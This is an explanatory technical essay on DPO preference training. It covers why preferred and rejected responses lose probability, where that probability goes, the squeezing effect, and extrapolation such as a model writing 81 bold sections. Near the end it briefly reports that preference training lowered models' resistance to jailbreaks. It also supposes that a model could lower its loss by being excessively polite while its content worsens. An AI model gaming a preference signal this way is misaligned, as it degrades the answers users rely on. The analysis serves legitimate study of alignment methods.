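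**Dataset size.** Tajwar and colleagues also observed that falls get worse with more training pairs, and here theory supports them. In Theorem 8 of Razin and colleagues, which covers single-token answers with one pair per prompt, another pair $(\tilde{x}, \tilde{y}^+, \tilde{y}^-)$ affects $\ln \pi(y^+ \mid x)$ in proportion to $\langle \mathbf{h}_x, \mathbf{h}_{\tilde{x}} \rangle$ times the coefficient

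$$\mathbb{1}[y^+ = \tilde{y}^+] - \mathbb{1}[y^+ = \tilde{y}^-] + \pi(\tilde{y}^- \mid x) - \pi(\tilde{y}^+ \mid x)$$

All the inner products measured between embeddings of the test prompts were positive, so the sign of the coefficient determines whether training on another pair raises or lowers the probability of this pair's preferred token. The coefficient is negative if the other pair rejects the token that this pair prefers, but it can also be negative when the two pairs don't conflict. Suppose one prompt has "Yes" preferred to "No" and another has "Sure" preferred to "Never". If the model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.20 and "Never" 0.05 on the first prompt, the coefficient is −0.15. Training on the second prompt raises the probability of "Sure" on both prompts, and on the first, part of that increase comes from the probability of "Yes".

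*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports similar evidence from an experiment. One update on a single pair made the preferred response more likely and the rejected one less likely. Responses similar in meaning to the preferred one also became more likely, while unrelated responses barely changed. When updates from many pairs accumulated, each pair's gradient also changed the probabilities of related responses in other pairs. The paper calls this semantic spillover and considers it a possible cause of displacement.

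## Which responses gain the lost probability?

When training makes both responses in a pair less likely, other responses must become more likely. Razin and colleagues derive that the probability goes to tokens whose vectors point in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's. Ren and Sutherland argue that it goes to whatever output was already most likely. Fisch and colleagues study a toy model in which it goes to texts that repeat the words found only in the preferred response. All three results come from simplified models, and they can give different predictions for the same pair.

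### How much probability can a long response lose?

A response with a log-probability of −150 has a probability of about $10^{-65}$. If training reduced this probability to zero, all other responses together would gain only about $10^{-65}$. Log-probabilities of this size are typical for responses of ordinary length. *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2025) plots average log-probabilities between roughly −120 and −240 for the preferred and rejected responses in its DPO runs.

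The relevant probability is the total probability of a large class of similar responses, such as all refusals of a request. If a model refuses half the time and each refusal has a log-probability of −150, there must be about $7 \times 10^{64}$ different refusals. Training on one refusal can shift the probability of the whole class because refusals share tokens and contexts.

The drop in one response's log-probability is a poor measure of how much probability its whole class, such as all refusals, has lost. Suppose that every refusal starts with "I", every compliant answer starts with "Sure", and the model starts with "I" 90% of the time. If training halves the probability of "I" as the first token and changes nothing else, each refusal loses only 0.69 in log-probability, but the refusal rate drops from 90% to 45%. If training instead changes only the wording after "I", one particular refusal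 can lose 60 in log-probability while the refusal rate stays at 90%. Similarly, a correct maths solution can lose probability to other wordings of the same solution or to wrong answers.

Ren and Sutherland found that DPO changes the probabilities of similar responses together. They trained Pythia and Qwen1.5 models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 preference pairs, first with SFT and then with DPO. For 500 of the prompts, they also tracked responses absent from the training data, including ChatGPT's rephrasings of the preferred and rejected responses. Every type of response they tracked became less likely during DPO. Rephrasings of the preferred response fell faster than the preferred response itself, which training still pushed up directly. Rephrasings of the rejected response fell faster still, but more slowly than the rejected response itself.

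Such tracking can cover only a sample of the possible responses. Ren (2025) points out in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* that a vocabulary of $V$ tokens allows $V^L$ responses of length $L$. With 50,000 tokens and a length of 100, that is about $10^{470}$. Ren therefore chose 14 types of response to represent them, from rephrasings to random strings of words. If the probabilities of all the tracked types fall, the lost probability must have gone to responses outside the sample.

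### Tokens that point along the difference

Razin and colleagues answer the question exactly for a single prompt with one-token answers. They again let training adjust the hidden embedding $\mathbf{h}_x$ and the unembeddings $\mathbf{W}$ directly. For every token $z$ outside the pair, the log-probability changes at a rate proportional to

$$\bigl\langle \mathbf{W}_z,\; \mathbf{W}_{y^+} - \mathbf{W}_{y^-} \bigr\rangle + c$$

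where $c$ is the same for all these tokens. The inner product appears because a DPO step moves the hidden embedding along $\mathbf{W}_{y^+} - \mathbf{W}_{y^-}$. The tokens that gain most in log-probability are therefore those whose unembeddings point furthest along the difference between the preferred and rejected ones.

An invented example with two-dimensional vectors shows how a token of opposite meaning can gain probability. The preferred response is "No" and the dispreferred response is "Never". With the unembeddings held fixed for now, training moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the unembedding of "No" minus that of "Never", which is $(-1, 0.2) - (-1.2, -0.2) = (0.2, 0.4)$.

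| Token | Unembedding | Probability | Inner product with (0.2, 0.4) | Change in log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "No" (preferred) | (−1, 0.2) | 0.6 | −0.12 | −0.024 |
| "Never" (rejected) | (−1.2, −0.2) | 0.2 | −0.32 | −0.224 |
| "Yes" | (1, 0) | 0.2 | +0.20 | +0.296 |

The last column is each token's inner product minus the probability-weighted average over the three tokens, −0.096. The gap between "No" and "Never" widens by 0.2, so the loss falls, but only "Yes" gains probability.

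In this example, the first coordinate separates negative answers from affirmative ones. "Never" is further to the negative side than "No", so moving away from "Never" means moving towards "Yes". If the first coordinate of "Never" were −1, like that of "No", the shared negative meaning would cancel exactly, leaving a difference of (0, 0.4). "No" would then gain 0.048 and "Yes" would lose 0.032. Similar meanings therefore don't guarantee a reversal, which also depends on which of the two tokens lies further along the direction they share.

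Training the unembeddings as well adds $0.6\,\|\mathbf{h}_x\|^2$ to the change for "No" and subtracts $0.4\,\|\mathbf{h}_x\|^2$ from the change for "Yes". "No" then falls only if the hidden embedding is shorter than 0.2, but "Yes" still gains at lengths up to about 0.86. Between these lengths, both gain at the expense of "Never". An answer of opposite meaning can thus become more likely even when the preferred answer also does.

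Razin and colleagues offer a geometric reason why unrelated or opposite tokens might gain probability in real models. They split the difference $\mathbf{W}_{y^+} - \mathbf{W}_{y^-}$ into a part along the preferred token's unembedding and a part perpendicular to it. The perpendicular part was longer in every model and pair they examined. Most of the movement is therefore unrelated to the preferred token's direction, so tokens with other meanings can gain. The measurement doesn't predict which tokens will gain, since a perpendicular direction can just as well favour a harmless synonym.

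For longer responses, their Theorem 7 adds a comparison of hidden embeddings. Consider a response $\mathbf{z}$ whose first token differs from the first tokens of both responses in the pair. Besides the unembedding of its first token, the change in its log-probability depends on

$$\sum_{k}\sum_{k'} \beta^+_{k,k'}\, \langle \mathbf{h}^z_k, \mathbf{h}^+_{k'} \rangle \;-\; \sum_{k}\sum_{k'} \beta^-_{k,k'}\, \langle \mathbf{h}^z_k, \mathbf{h}^-_{k'} \rangle$$

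where $\mathbf{h}^z_k$ is the hidden embedding from which the model predicts the $k$-th token of $\mathbf{z}$. The coefficients $\beta^+$ and $\beta^-$ lie between −2 and 2 and depend on the model's predictions, like those behind the CHES score. If all of them were 1, the rule would have the same form as for single tokens: a response would gain if its summed embedding pointed along the difference between the sums for the preferred and rejected responses. But Razin and colleagues consider it difficult to determine the typical signs of the coefficients for an arbitrary response. With a negative coefficient, resemblance to the preferred response lowers the probability of $\mathbf{z}$. The theorem therefore gives a formula for any particular response but no general description of the winners.

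### Which tokens gained in the single-prompt experiments?

In their experiments with one prompt and one-token answers, Razin and colleagues also recorded, after 5, 25 and 100 steps, which three tokens had gained the most probability since the start of training. The counts below cover only runs in which the loss fell at every step.

When the pair was "Yes" over "No", the tokens that gained the most probability were forms of "Yes" or close synonyms in all three models. Tokens with opposite meanings were among the top gainers only when the two answers in the pair were similar. The table gives the main gains for these similar pairs, averaged over the runs in which the token was among the top three. A space inside the quotation marks is part of the token.

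| Model and pair | After 5 steps | After 25 steps | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B, "No" over "Never" (8 runs) | "Yes" +0.40 in 8 runs; "No" +0.27 in 4 | " no" +0.90 in 8 runs | " No" +0.44 and " no" +0.40 in 8 runs |
| Gemma-2B, "No" over "Never" (10 runs) | "No" +0.82 in 10 runs; "Yeah" +0.13 in 1 | "No" +0.86 in 10 runs | "No" +0.84 in 10 runs |
| Llama-3-8B, "Sure" over "Yes" (5 runs) | "Sure" +0.79 in 4 runs; "Perhaps" +0.34 in 1 | "Sure" +0.85 in 5 runs | "Sure" +0.86 in 5 runs |

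The reversal was consistent only in OLMo-1B, where after five steps "Yes" was among the top three tokens in every run. In Gemma-2B, "yes" was in the top three in two runs, with an average gain of only 0.004, and "Yeah" was in the top three in one. In Llama-3-8B, "No", "Never", "Maybe" and "Perhaps" were each in the top three in one run, with gains between 0.11 and 0.34. By step 25, the top three no longer included any token of opposite meaning for any of these pairs. Most of the probability in OLMo-1B was at that point on " no", which means the same as the preferred answer.

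Base models, which had not undergone the initial fine-tuning, gave similarly mixed results. In Gemma-2B, training on "No" over "Never" raised the probability of "Yes" by 0.40 in seven of ten runs after five steps, but the effect was again gone by step 25. OLMo-1B, which had the clearest reversal after fine-tuning, showed no reversal without it. In Llama-3-8B, trained on "Sure" over "Yes", the token " certain" gained 0.93 in probability by step 25, but by step 100 nearly all the probability was on "Sure". Measuring only at the end would have missed the temporary shift to " certain".

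The theorem suggests why the leading token can change. It describes growth in log-probability, so a token's gain in probability is its growth rate times its current probability. Suppose "Yes" starts at 0.2 with a growth rate of 0.3, and " no" starts at 0.001 with a rate of 0.8. At first, "Yes" gains 0.06 per unit of training and " no" only 0.0008. But the ratio of " no" to "Yes" grows by a factor of $e^{0.5}$ per unit, so " no" overtakes "Yes" after about 11 units if the rates stay constant. The best-aligned tokens would therefore replace the initially likely ones in the lead as training continues. This fits the OLMo-1B runs, although the rates in a real network change as it trains.

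The early steps may be more relevant to ordinary preference training, because a typical run passes over each pair once or a few times, whereas these runs repeated one pair for 100 steps. But an ordinary run also applies updates from thousands of other pairs in between, and those updates also change the probabilities of responses to the prompt.

### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland start from the downward push on the rejected response. Consider one position at which the model gives its favourite token a probability of 0.80, the preferred token 0.15 and the rejected token 0.05. Gradient descent on $\ln \pi(y^-)$ alone, with a separate logit for each token and a step size of 1, changes the logit of token $j$ by

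$$\pi(j) - \mathbb{1}[j = y^-]$$

The rejected token's logit falls by 0.95, and every other token's logit rises by that token's probability, which is 0.80 for the favourite and 0.15 for the preferred token. After the softmax, the probabilities are about 0.902 for the favourite, 0.088 for the preferred token and 0.010 for the rejected token. In this example of the squeezing effect, the favourite gains about 0.10, of which 0.04 comes from the rejected token and 0.06 from the preferred token.

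| | Favourite | Preferred | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.800 | 0.150 | 0.050 |
| After one negative step | 0.902 | 0.088 | 0.010 |
| After two negative steps | 0.957 | 0.042 | 0.002 |
| After one DPO step from the start | 0.652 | 0.333 | 0.015 |

The second negative step lowers the rejected token's probability by only 0.008 but raises the most likely token's probability by 0.055. Pushing down a token that is already unlikely barely changes its probability and mainly makes the distribution more peaked.

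For a small negative step, a token other than the rejected one gains probability if it starts above $\sum_j \pi(j)^2 - \pi(y^-)$. In the example, this threshold is 0.615, and only the most likely token exceeds it. If the rejected token instead had a probability of 0.5 and the other two had 0.4 and 0.1, the threshold would be negative and both of those would gain. Squeezing is therefore worst when the distribution is peaked and the rejected token is unlikely. Ren and Sutherland expect this combination in off-policy training, where another model or a person wrote the rejected response.

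DPO also pushes the preferred response up, which changes logit $j$ by $\mathbb{1}[j = y^+] - \pi(j)$. If the preferred and dispreferred tokens follow the same text, the $\pi(j)$ terms cancel, as they did for free logits, and the favourite's logit stays the same. In the last row of the table, the preferred token's probability more than doubles and the favourite's falls.

The cancellation ends once the two responses diverge. If one response is "The answer is 12 because" and the other is "The answer is 15 since", the model predicts each token after the numbers from a different prefix. The distribution that the upward push subtracts therefore no longer matches the one that the downward push adds. At positions in the rejected response, only the downward push acts directly, and it shifts probability towards the most likely token there.

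The update also changes probabilities in other contexts, because the model uses the same parameters for all of them. The size of the change depends on how similar the model's gradients are in the two contexts. Unlikely tokens have larger gradients than likely ones, so the squeeze can outweigh the upward push in a context that resembles those of both pushes. Ren and Sutherland acknowledge that the effect is more complicated when both pushes act on whole sequences, and their guarantee that the most likely token gains probability covers only the negative step.

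### Does squeezing occur in real models?

To find the missing probability in their DPO runs, Ren and Sutherland took the probability of the model's most likely token at each position in a preferred response and added up the logarithms. Within eight passes over the data, this sum rose from −113 to −63. In a 100-token response, this would mean that the most likely token's typical probability rose from 0.32 to 0.53. The sum also rose faster than the log-probability of preferred responses did during SFT, which went from −130 to −90. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this growing concentration of probability on the most likely tokens explains why preference-tuned models sometimes repeat phrases.

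*Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) repeats this kind of measurement with Pythia-410M on Anthropic's dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness judgements. DPO lowered the log-probability of preferred responses by 11.90 and that of rejected ones by 26.35, while that of the most likely tokens rose by 5.85. The log-probability of unrelated responses fell more than twice as much as that of preferred ones, though the paper gives the drop as 24.76 in one place and 27.55 in another. The paper also reproduces the pattern in logistic regression by repeatedly lowering the probability of classes that are already unlikely.

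Ren and Sutherland tested the role of unlikely rejected responses more directly by fine-tuning a model on both the preferred and the rejected responses before DPO, so that the rejected ones started out more likely. During DPO, the probabilities of other responses fell more slowly and those of the favourite tokens rose more slowly, as the theory predicts. *Gradient-Gated DPO* applied the same procedure to Pythia-410M. Compared with plain DPO, unrelated responses lost less (20.27 instead of 27.55), but preferred responses lost slightly more (12.20). In that model, squeezing explains some of the loss for unrelated responses, but reducing it this way didn't reduce the loss for preferred ones.

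The measurements show that predictions became more concentrated, but they do not fully establish that the tokens that were most likely before DPO gained probability. Ren and Sutherland identified the most likely token afresh at each measurement. If one token starts at 0.4 and another rises from 0.1 to 0.7, the measured value rises from 0.4 to 0.7 even though the first token became less likely. A stricter test would identify the most likely tokens before DPO begins and track the probabilities of those same tokens.

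The sum of the logarithms is also not the log-probability of any text that the model would write. At every position, the model predicts the next token from the actual beginning of the preferred response, even if its most likely tokens at earlier positions were different. Joining the most likely tokens together may therefore produce nonsense. As preferred responses become less likely, the model generates these beginnings less often, so the measurement covers contexts that matter less and less for its output.

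### Repeating the words that differ

In the word-count model of Fisch and colleagues, preferring "the cat sat" to "the dog sat" eventually leads to "cat cat cat". The mathematics of the model shows how the probability gets there. If each word $i$ has a weight $\theta_i$, the log-probability of a text $y$ with $n$ words is

$$\log \pi(y) = \sum_i c_i(y)\, \theta_i - n \log \sum_i e^{\theta_i}$$

where $c_i(y)$ is the number of times word $i$ occurs in it. If both responses have the same length, the second term cancels in the DPO loss. Every step then changes the weights in proportion to $\Delta = c(y^+) - c(y^-)$, the difference between the word counts. From equal weights, training therefore leads to $\theta = \tau \Delta$, with a number $\tau$ that grows with each step.

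In the example, the weight of "cat" is then $\tau$, that of "dog" is $-\tau$ and those of the shared words are zero. With a vocabulary of just these four words, the probabilities develop as follows:

| $\tau$ | "the cat sat" | "the dog sat" | "cat cat cat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0156 | 0.0156 | 0.0156 |
| 0.69 | 0.0219 | 0.0055 | 0.0878 |
| 3 | 0.0019 | 0.000005 | 0.7471 |

The preferred text's probability first rises a little because "cat" becomes more likely. It then falls because the losses for "the" and "sat" outweigh the gain for "cat". The proof by Fisch and colleagues allows for this initial rise, since it shows a continual fall only in an upper bound on the preferred text's probability. At $\tau = 3$, the log-probabilities of the pair differ by 6, which at $\beta = 0.1$ gives a margin of only 0.6. The collapse can therefore come long before the loss is near zero.

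In general, the lost probability goes to texts made up only of the words whose counts in the preferred text most exceed their counts in the rejected text. The preferred text loses probability to them fastest when it contains many different words and differs from the rejected text in only a few. If the two texts share no words, the preferred text may not lose probability at all. For example, when "the good cat" is preferred over "a bad dog", all three preferred words gain equally. With a vocabulary of six words, the probability of "the good cat" starts at 1/216 and approaches 1/27, the same as every other three-word sequence of "the", "good" and "cat".

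Modern language models take word order into account. After "cat", they give a second "cat" a very low probability, and training on one pair about cats won't change that. The result is better taken as a warning that training rewards only what distinguishes the two responses. If preferred responses differ from rejected ones mainly in being more polite, a model could lower its loss by being excessively polite, even if the content that both responses share gets worse. This is an extrapolation from the toy model, since Fisch and colleagues don't measure which responses gain probability in their experiments with real models.

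### When the predictions agree and conflict

In both the word-count result and the theorem by Razin and colleagues, training moves the parameters along the difference between the preferred response's vector and the rejected response's vector. These vectors are word counts in the first case and unembeddings in the second. Another response gains probability if its own vector points in the direction of that difference. Squeezing instead depends on how likely a response already is, regardless of how closely it resembles the preferred or rejected response.

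Squeezing and alignment predict the same result if the most probable alternative also points along the difference. If "Yes" had been the most probable token in the example with "No" and "Never", both would have raised its probability. The predictions conflict if the most probable alternative resembles the rejected response. For example, if a token "Nope" is added with the unembedding (−1.1, 0) and a probability of 0.7, and "No", "Never" and "Yes" have 0.1 each, a pure negative step on the logits raises the log-probability of "Nope" at a rate of 0.28 and lowers that of "Yes" at a rate of 0.32. A DPO step that moves only the hidden embedding instead lowers the log-probability of "Nope" at a rate of 0.042 and raises that of "Yes" at a rate of 0.378. Real training changes the logits through both routes, and their relative strength depends on the lengths of the embeddings and on how much the contexts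 overlap.

Squeezing also differs from the word-count result in its starting distribution. Fisch and colleagues begin with equal weights, so every text starts out equally likely. A pretrained model already gives some texts much more probability than others, and a text like "cat cat cat" may start so low that its log-probability would have to rise enormously before it appeared in samples. Over a short training run, likely responses should therefore gain most of the lost probability, even if unlikely ones grow faster in relative terms.

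Single-token experiments on real models show directly which tokens gained probability, but these tokens changed within 25 steps and differed between models. In the experiments with full responses, nearly every response that researchers tracked lost probability while the model's predictions became more concentrated. This pattern fits squeezing best, but it doesn't show whether the tokens that gained probability lead to good answers. To find out, researchers need to sample complete answers from the trained model and judge them. Razin and colleagues found it hard in general to sort the responses that gained probability into benign and catastrophic ones, so they turned to unsafe requests, where a judge can classify each answer as a refusal or not.

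## Does the probability reach behaviour the preference data never covered?

In a strict sense, it must. If the total probability of a preferred and a rejected response falls, the lost probability goes to responses outside that pair. But many of these only reword the preferred response. It matters more whether probability also reaches kinds of behaviour that appear in none of the raters' comparisons, and whether that behaviour is worse.

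### Evidence from small models

*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) compares DPO with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm widely used for RLHF. Xu and colleagues trained small networks on eight prompts, each with eight possible responses, one of them correct. The preference dataset compared only some of these responses. Compared with the reference model, DPO raised the probability of several responses the dataset didn't cover, in one case from 0.11 to 0.23. PPO's separate reward model also overrated uncovered responses, but PPO kept their probability low and found the best policy. Xu and colleagues credit PPO's KL penalty, which applies to every response the model samples during training, including those outside the dataset.

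The experiment shows that uncovered responses gain probability, but not that this probability comes from preferred responses. Some of it could come from rejected responses, which lose probability in any successful run.

For a real language model, the evidence is less direct. In *Rethinking DPO*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) trained a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters on 1% of UltraFeedback for 100 passes. Under DPO, the logarithm of the pair's combined probability, $\log(\pi(y^+) + \pi(y^-))$, fell steadily, and they infer that irrelevant or inconsistent responses became more likely. However, this quantity adds almost no information to the two separate log-probabilities, because it nearly equals the larger one. If they are −150 and −160, for example, it is −149.99995. Its fall confirms displacement, but determining whether the probability moved to rewordings or to nonsense would require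 sampling from the trained model.

### Does a response with zero probability stay at zero?

Xu and colleagues also give a theoretical example with three responses. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and raters prefer the first to the second. A policy with probabilities of 0.1, 0 and 0.9 minimises the DPO loss, even though it usually produces a response that the reference model never would. The RLHF objective rules this policy out because the KL penalty would be infinite.

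Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient Imbalance in Direct Preference Optimization*, reply that DPO training can't reach this policy. They assume that every response has its own score, that the gradients of different scores are nearly orthogonal, and that these gradients have similar lengths. One pass over the data then changes a response's probability by

$$\Delta \pi(y) = \gamma\, \pi(y) \Bigl( w(y) - \sum_{j} w(j)\, \pi(j) \Bigr)$$

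where $\gamma$ is a step size. The weight $w(y)$ adds up the pairs that contain $y$, counting them as positive if $y$ is preferred and negative if it is rejected, with more weight on pairs that the model fits badly. Since the change is proportional to $\pi(y)$, a response with zero probability stays at zero.

The two results are compatible, because Xu and colleagues describe which policies minimise the loss, while Ma and colleagues describe which ones training can reach from a given starting point. But Ma and colleagues' reply barely applies to language models, because a softmax gives every text some positive probability. The important question for these models is how much a small probability can grow.

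Under the same formula's assumptions, an unseen response has $w(y) = 0$, so all unseen responses to a prompt change in probability by the same factor, as they do with free logits. Their probability rises when the rejected responses outweigh the preferred ones in the sum. Suppose the preferred response has a probability of 0.05, the rejected one 0.15 and all unseen responses together 0.80. As training widens the gap, the unseen total rises to 0.822, at which point the preferred and rejected responses are equally likely, and then falls as the preferred response takes most of the probability. The gain is small, and the unseen responses keep the same probabilities relative to each other as in the reference model.

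*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) and *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* both contain a theorem making the stronger claim that a gradient step leaves the probability of an uncovered response unchanged. The proof by Pan and colleagues treats the log-ratio of each response as a free quantity. This can't hold exactly, because probabilities must add up to one. If a preferred response rises from 0.40 to 0.44 and a rejected one falls from 0.30 to 0.27, the probabilities of the other responses must fall by 0.01 in total.

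All these results leave out the shared parameters through which real models generalise. Ma and colleagues justify assuming orthogonal gradients partly by noting that random vectors in a large space are nearly orthogonal, but the gradients of similar texts are not random. In Razin and colleagues' experiments, "Yes" gained far more probability than other unseen tokens when OLMo-1B learned to prefer "No" to "Never". Shared parameters let training favour particular unseen responses, which the formula doesn't allow.

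In their introduction, Ma and colleagues say the root cause of DPO's bias towards unseen responses is that its loss produces unequal gradients for preferred and rejected responses. But in their detailed analysis, they find that the loss may not be responsible, and that PPO does better because a penalty keeps it near the reference model. Xu and colleagues also attribute PPO's advantage to this penalty.

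They also tested a milder version of the synthetic task, with 20 prompts and 20 responses whose value declined gradually with distance from the best one. Hiding some of the prompt–response combinations from training caused no apparent problem: DPO's average reward was 4.28 with nothing hidden, 3.98 with 20% hidden and 4.71 with 40% hidden. They suspect that the problem arises only in extreme cases like the eight-by-eight task, where all responses but one are equally bad. That is plausible for toy problems of this size, but a preference dataset for a language model leaves out nearly all possible prompt–response combinations.

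### Preferring three bold sections to two

The clearest case of probability moving far outside the data comes from an experiment with a real language model. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model can improve by learning from pairs in which both responses are worse than its own. They used the number of sections with bold headings as a measure of quality they could control. They had Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct write answers with an exact number of sections, checked the counts automatically, and trained the same model on 16,384 examples. They then counted the sections in its answers to new prompts.

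| Training | Preferred or imitated | Rejected | Average sections afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 5.9 |
| SFT | 9 sections | – | 24.6 |
| SFT | 3 sections | – | 4.4 |
| SFT | 2 sections | – | 2.9 |
| DPO | 3 sections | 2 sections | 81.1 |
| DPO | 2 sections | 3 sections | 1.1 |
| DPO | 3 sections | 3 sections | 6.1 |

Training the model to imitate answers with three sections made it write fewer sections, as expected. Training it with DPO to prefer three sections over two made it write 81.1 on average, with nearly every word turned into a heading. Two control runs rule out a general side effect of DPO, because reversing the preference lowered the number of sections and training on pairs with equal section counts barely changed it.

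A simple model shows how this can happen. Suppose that training can change only one thing, a parameter $\theta$ that favours sections in general, so that the probability of an answer with $k$ sections is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(k)\, e^{\theta k}$. The gap between the log-probabilities of three and two sections is then its initial value plus $\theta$, so DPO keeps raising $\theta$. The log-probability of an answer with $k$ sections changes at the rate

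$$\frac{d \ln \pi(k)}{d\theta} = k - \mathbb{E}[k]$$

where $\mathbb{E}[k]$ is the model's current average. At the start, this is $3 - 5.9 = -2.9$ for the preferred response and $2 - 5.9 = -3.9$ for the rejected one. Both lose probability from the first step, and answers with more than 5.9 sections gain it. If the initial counts follow a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts, the numbers develop as follows:

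| $\theta$ | Average sections | Probability of 3 | Probability of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.9 | 0.094 | 0.048 |
| 0.30 | 8.0 | 0.029 | 0.011 |
| 2.62 | 81.1 | about $5 \times 10^{-31}$ | about $2 \times 10^{-32}$ |

If readers like about eight sections best, training improves the model until it reaches the second row and then makes it much worse, because it pushes towards more sections throughout. The pairs show that three sections are better than two, but not when adding more stops helping, and the DPO loss has no target that would stop the growth. A pair with eight sections preferred to eighty would provide one.

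In this simple model, displacement and extrapolation are the same event. Geng and colleagues don't report likelihoods for the bold-section experiment, so it isn't direct evidence that the preferred responses lost probability. Still, a model that turns almost every word into a heading probably produces three-section answers less often than it did before training. The simple model also predicts that SFT on nine sections would bring the average to nine, but the average was 24.6, so some of the overshoot may not come from contrastive training.

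### Weak pairs that improved stronger models

The same kind of extrapolation can be useful with ordinary responses. Geng and colleagues removed all responses from UltraFeedback that came from models rated close to or above Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on a public leaderboard. They trained two Llama models on the remaining pairs and averaged each model's scores on eight tests of knowledge, mathematics, coding and other skills. SFT on the preferred responses lowered the 3-billion-parameter model's average from 57.8 to 54.0, while DPO raised it from 57.8 to 59.0. For the 8-billion-parameter model, SFT lowered the average from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO raised it from 63.9 to 64.5.

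In another experiment, the preferred responses were the 8-billion-parameter model's own answers, so none was better than what it could already write. The model was trained on 50,000 prompts to prefer these answers to the smaller model's. Its average score rose from 63.9 to 64.3, whereas SFT on its own answers lowered it to 62.7 and training on the reversed preference lowered it to 63.2. The 0.4-point gain is small, but the drop in the reversed run shows that the direction of the preference mattered.

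The largest gains came from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an openly documented model that had undergone only SFT. Geng and colleagues paired responses from a small model with those of an even smaller one from the same family and always labelled the larger model's response as preferred:

| Preference data | Average of 11 tests |
|---|---|
| None (Tülu-3-8B-SFT) | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 61.1 |
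| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 data, with responses from much stronger models | 63.0 |

Not all of this is extrapolation beyond the preferred responses. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen model is about as good as Tülu-3-8B-SFT on average (57.5), but it scores 63.1 on a set of competition mathematics problems where Tülu scores 31.2. Tülu's rise to 42.6 on that test could come from learning from a model that is better at those problems. The other two datasets give clearer evidence of extrapolation. Llama 3.2 3B scores 75.7 on school maths problems and the smaller Llama model scores 44.4, yet training Tülu to prefer the larger model's responses raised its score from 76.0 to 81.5. The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model is 11.4 points weaker than Tülu on average, and its responses still helped Tülu improve.

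Geng and colleagues explain the gains with a theorem about a simple classifier, the student, that learns from two others, its teachers. Each classifier is a vector, and its accuracy depends only on its angle to the true vector. Where the teachers disagree about an input, training pushes the student towards the stronger teacher's label. On average, the student then moves along the difference between the teachers' unit vectors, which points partly towards the truth even if both teachers are worse than the student. Write $\alpha_0$, $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ for the cosines between the truth and the student, the stronger teacher and the weaker one, and $e_0$, $e_c$ and $e_r$ for the parts of their unit vectors perpendicular to the truth, which are their errors. The student improves at first if

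$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2) \;>\; \alpha_0\, \langle e_0,\, e_c - e_r \rangle$$

The right side is large only if the teachers' errors reinforce the student's. In high dimensions, random errors are nearly orthogonal, so this rarely happens. With more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of teacher pairs with accuracies of 70% and 60% can improve a student that is 80% accurate.

The theorem guarantees an improvement only with the right amount of training. If all the errors in this example are orthogonal, the student's accuracy peaks at 80.2%. Training further in the same direction eventually lowers it to 57%, worse than either teacher, because the student copies the difference between them, including their errors. This decline is the counterpart of the runaway headings. The analysis can't describe displacement itself, because each input has only two labels, which leaves no unseen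 response to gain probability.

The model also extrapolates from differences that nobody intended to teach. Training Tülu to prefer Qwen 3B's responses over Qwen 1.5B's lowered its average score from 90.1 to 74.7 on three tests of resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Geng and colleagues suspect the score fell because the 3B model is itself easier to jailbreak than the 1.5B model (57.6 against 71.1). However, the score also fell to 82.0 with the Llama pairs, where the preferred model is more resistant than the rejected one, and to 79.1 with the original Tülu 3 data. The prompts that all these datasets share may explain part of the decline.

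### Does the difference matter more than the quality?

Pan and colleagues reach a nearly opposite conclusion with the same starting model, Tülu-3-8B-SFT. They used a reward model to rank five responses per prompt. On UltraFeedback prompts, when they kept the worst response as the rejected one and improved the preferred response from low to best, the model's score on AlpacaEval 2, an automated comparison of chat answers, rose from 25.8 to 36.5. When they kept the best response as the preferred one and varied the rejected response, the score stayed between 33.6 and 36.5. With identical preferred responses, widening the quality gap added only 0.8 to 1.4 points.

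The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Geng and colleagues built 21 datasets from Qwen models of different sizes and found that a larger quality gap helped only up to about 0.55 points on a five-point scale. If Pan and colleagues' pairs were already past that point, a larger gap would add little. Even their weakest combination, low over worst, raised the AlpacaEval score from 12.7 to 25.8.

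Once preferred responses are better than the model's own, Geng and colleagues found that improving them further brings quickly diminishing returns, while Pan and colleagues found continued gains. Part of this disagreement may come from the tests. Pan and colleagues rely mainly on AlpacaEval, where scores vary widely with the training data, while Geng and colleagues average AlpacaEval scores with those from ten other tests.

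Pan and colleagues also argue from theory that a model can't be expected to become much better than its preferred responses. If preferred responses come from a distribution $\pi_w$ and rejected ones independently from $\pi_l$, the policy that minimises the DPO loss is proportional to

$$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x) \left( \frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)} \right)^{1/\beta}$$

But this formula allows such gains. Suppose the reference model gives good answers half the time, and that 60% of preferred and 40% of rejected responses are good. At $\beta = 1$, the optimal policy gives good answers 69% of the time, and at $\beta = 0.1$ more than 99.9%. The model does better than the average preferred response because it gives good answers more often. It has to generalise through shared parameters to produce an answer better than any in the data, or one with 81 headings.

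### What do rejected responses contribute on new prompts?

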